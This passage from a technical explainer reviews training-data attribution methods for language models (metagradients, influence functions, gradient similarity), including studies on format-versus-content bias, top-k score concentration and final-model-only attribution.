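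The developer can also score a property instead of an example. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* makes each data weight a function of the example's features and uses the chain rule to differentiate with respect to that function's parameters. In the simplest case, every example with some property gets the weight 1 + ψ, and the derivative with respect to ψ is the sum of those examples' scores. She could label every training request that contains "kill" and compare the scores for those that are refused with the scores for those that get a helpful answer. This uses the whole list instead of five examples, but it can't separate the effects of two properties that always occur together.

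Competing explanations are also a problem in real data. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues that used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing the top half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and of isolated odd tokens in harmless text.

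Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and, during training, penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. Toxicity on new prompts fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Part of that improvement may come from using a penalty instead of removal, so we can't tell how much the better scores contributed.

### Form against content

Training examples with similar subjects often have similar answer formats, which makes it hard to tell which similarity an attribution method has found. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code. The formats belong to three classes: true/false or yes/no, a choice of four labelled options, and JSON, a structured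 data format.

For each of the 35 combinations, they computed the loss gradients of 64 examples. They then measured the cosine between gradients from different combinations, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because individual gradients are noisy, they divided each cosine by the highest value we would expect, given how well the examples within each combination agree with one another. If the average cosine is 0.04 within one combination and 0.09 within another, the highest cosine we would expect between them is √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06, so a measured cosine of 0.024 counts as 0.024 / 0.06 = 0.4.

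| What the two combinations share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Class of answer format, but not benchmark | about 0.4 |
| Benchmark, but not class of answer format | about 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 |

The pattern held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of pretraining and post-training they tested.

Kim and colleagues also examined the training data that LESS had selected for three targets. Multiple-choice answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as in the pool of candidates, but this raised their share only from 0.9% to about 3%. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH as in the pool, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, a question-answering test.

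The study tests gradient similarity, the quantity behind TracIn and LESS, but not influence functions or exact metagradients, and it includes no retraining. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores, but they object to interpreting the selected data as evidence of shared skills. Their averages mostly compare different questions, so two examples that share a particular fact could still have similar gradients.

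### Do exact scores favour form too?

Part of the result must reflect how training works. If the gradients of true/false and multiple-choice mathematics questions are at right angles, a training step on one kind has almost no immediate effect on the other.

An exact metagradient also includes what later steps do to that effect, and this could change the ranking. Suppose one training example shares a query's format and another shares its content, with gradient products of 0.4 and 0.01. Many examples share a format, so the loss may curve steeply in that direction. We can take the two directions to have curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and use the multipliers from the earlier comparison with SOURCE:

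| Shared with the query | Gradient product | Multiplier from SOURCE | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Content | 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.063 |

The content example now has the larger effect, because later steps correct almost everything a single example contributes to the format. Whether format directions really are this steep is unknown.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found more direct evidence of a fault in the approximations. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same made-up value. They then asked the model about these facts in a format that did not appear in the documents stating them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents first.

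TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but under 10% when there were 50. Adding distractors, which copied the query's format but described an irrelevant function, reduced its success to nearly zero. EK-FAC did better, but its success also fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents grew, and distractors reduced it further.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to a few important tokens, such as the function's value. If the finished model assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact from a token and p is 0.99, this factor cuts that token's gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be. The researchers removed the factor by computing the scores with a different loss, and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, these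 changes together raised the success of simple gradient products from 1% to 100%.

An exact metagradient shouldn't need this repair, because it uses the gradient from the step when the model was still learning the fact. But finding the documents that state a fact is different from measuring influence, because a distractor may help the model by teaching it the query's format, and removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact may change very little. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues did measure the effects of retraining, and the change of loss improved the results by up to 4.9 times.

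Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models suggest that exact scores also depend on the form of a training example. The training data included worked examples laid out like the test, the same kind of calculation written as verbal procedures or code traces, and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176". In a 100-step window where exact scores predicted the results of retraining well, worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among the data with extreme scores as in the training data overall. Verbal procedures were about as common as expected by chance.

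Lee and colleagues then continued training from a checkpoint that solved 17 of 200 test problems, leaving out one kind of data at a time. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Data left out | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

This result comes from retraining, so it can't be an artifact of approximation. The model depended on seeing calculations in the test's layout, and the same kind of calculation written in words was no substitute. But the test accepted only exact answers, so a model that had lost the layout could fail even if it could still do the arithmetic. Layout also wasn't the whole explanation, because isolated facts mattered even though they didn't share it.

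An experiment with exact metagradients could settle how much of the preference for form comes from the approximations:

1. Fine-tune a small model on equal amounts of all 35 combinations from Kim and colleagues, using a metasmooth recipe.
2. For new mathematics questions with lettered options, measure the log-probability of the right letter. Also measure the difference between the right letter and a wrong one, which cancels anything that merely teaches the model to answer with a letter.
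3. Compute an exact metagradient for each measurement, along with gradient products from the same run.
4. Compare the scores of examples that share only the format with those of examples that share only the subject.
5. Remove equal numbers of each and retrain.

If gradient products favour format while exact scores and retraining favour subject, the approximations cause the preference for format. If all three favour format on both measurements, training itself responds mainly to format. If the preference disappears when we compare the right letter with a wrong one, the choice of measurement caused it. None of the studies described here includes this experiment.

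### Why a short list can mislead

Even when the top scores are accurate, they may add up to very little. A simple check is the share of the total absolute score that the top k examples hold:

share(k) = (sum of the k largest absolute scores) / (sum of all absolute scores).

Suppose the chatbot had 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and the scores outside the top five average 0.002 in absolute value. The top five scores add up to 0.123, which is 0.6% of the total of about 20.1 for all the absolute scores. If the model's log-probability for refusing is 3 higher than for answering, it is about 20 times as likely to refuse as to answer. The scores predict that removing the top five examples would lower the difference to 2.877. Refusal would still be about 18 times as likely, so the five most influential examples don't explain it.

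The scores' absolute values can add up to a large total even when the signed scores nearly cancel. Under Adam, as we saw earlier, the signed scores must add up to almost zero, and Chen and colleagues found that the average score for each query was close to zero in their experiments. The check therefore uses absolute scores. With signed scores, the total could be so close to zero that the top five would seem to account for 500% of it.

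The share is easier to interpret when compared with what unremarkable scores would give. If 10,000 scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the top five hold about 0.2% of the total absolute score, and the top 24% hold half. In Chen, Luo and Pan's study of induction heads, the top 10% of texts held up to half of all the positive influence, which is close to the 44% a bell curve would give. Errors in approximate scores also add to the total, so they can hide a real concentration.

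The bottom of the list matters as much as the top. In the window that Lee and colleagues validated, worked examples and isolated facts were unusually common at both ends, and their average scores were close to zero. Reading only one end would make worked examples look either helpful or harmful. Yet leaving out all the worked examples stopped the model from solving any test problems, so a group with an average score near zero can still be essential.

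The order within the list can also change with the random seed. *Small edits, large models* (2026) computed exact scores for 236 documents and warns that validation within a single run doesn't detect this kind of noise.

### Explaining a finished model

Many people who want to explain a finished model don't have the training code, data order and checkpoints needed to replay its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that this changes the question. With only the finished model and the data, we can ask how sensitive the model is to an example now, but we need the training algorithm to ask how much the example contributed to the model.

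They propose measuring this sensitivity by further training:

1. Start from the finished model and train it for longer on the full data.
2. Start from the same model again and train it for equally long without one example.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second. This removes the effect of the extra training itself, which matters because most models haven't reached a minimum.
4. Repeat with different random orders of the data and average the results.

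In the two-example model, the finished parameter is 0.75. The table compares further training with retraining from scratch.

| | Effect of leaving out a | Effect of leaving out b |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps of retraining from scratch | −0.75 | +0.125 |
| One further step | −0.313 | +0.188 |
| Two further steps | −0.516 | +0.359 |
| Ten further steps | −0.958 | +0.930 |

In the original run, a mattered six times as much as b, but further training makes them look increasingly alike because it starts from a point where b already has an error to correct. The results also depend on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should be.

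They show that the usual gradient methods can be derived as approximations to further training. Assuming a small change and ignoring the curvature gives gradient products at the final parameters, which match one further step exactly in the toy model. Including the curvature gives influence functions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, likewise interprets its influence scores as the trained model's response, not as a direct prediction of retraining.

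Wei and colleagues compared the scores from eight gradient methods with the results of further training on four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of film-review sentences. For the photographs, they left out each of 50 images in turn and repeated the further training with 100 random orders, for a total of 5,000 runs. They measured agreement by the cosine between each method's scores and the results of further training.

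Gradient products sometimes agreed well with further training at first, but the agreement faded as that training continued. Agreement declined less for influence functions, but it never matched the best that gradient products reached early on. Every method agreed much less well on photographs and text, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not approximate further training there at all. Averaging over more random orders helped, but most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20.

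So an outsider with a finished image or language model has no quick, reliable way to measure even its present sensitivity to its training examples. If the training data are public, the outsider can measure it for a few suspect examples by training the model further.

### The largest models so far

In the 2025 papers, exact metagradients were computed for fine-tuning language models with up to about two billion parameters. The largest 2026 case described here is the biosecurity experiment by Quirke and colleagues. Their model had seven billion parameters, most of them fixed, because they trained only the small set that LoRA adds.

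*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* also reports results for models with billions of parameters, but it learns data weights on smaller models and transfers them to larger ones, so these results don't necessarily involve computing a metagradient through a model that large. It usually fine-tunes a model with half a billion parameters and often differentiates through a tenth or a twentieth of the run at a time. Cutting the run into segments of only a few steps made the learned weights significantly worse.

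Methods that need less computation have been run on much larger models. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, the library by Quirke and colleagues computed gradient products for a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC scores for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Exact metagradients through a complete pretraining run have so far worked only for very small language models, such as Gunn's toy name model. Lee and colleagues' attempt with an 86-million-parameter model failed. For larger models, exact scores cover only the later training, so the pretraining text that taught the chatbot what "kill" means would have no score.
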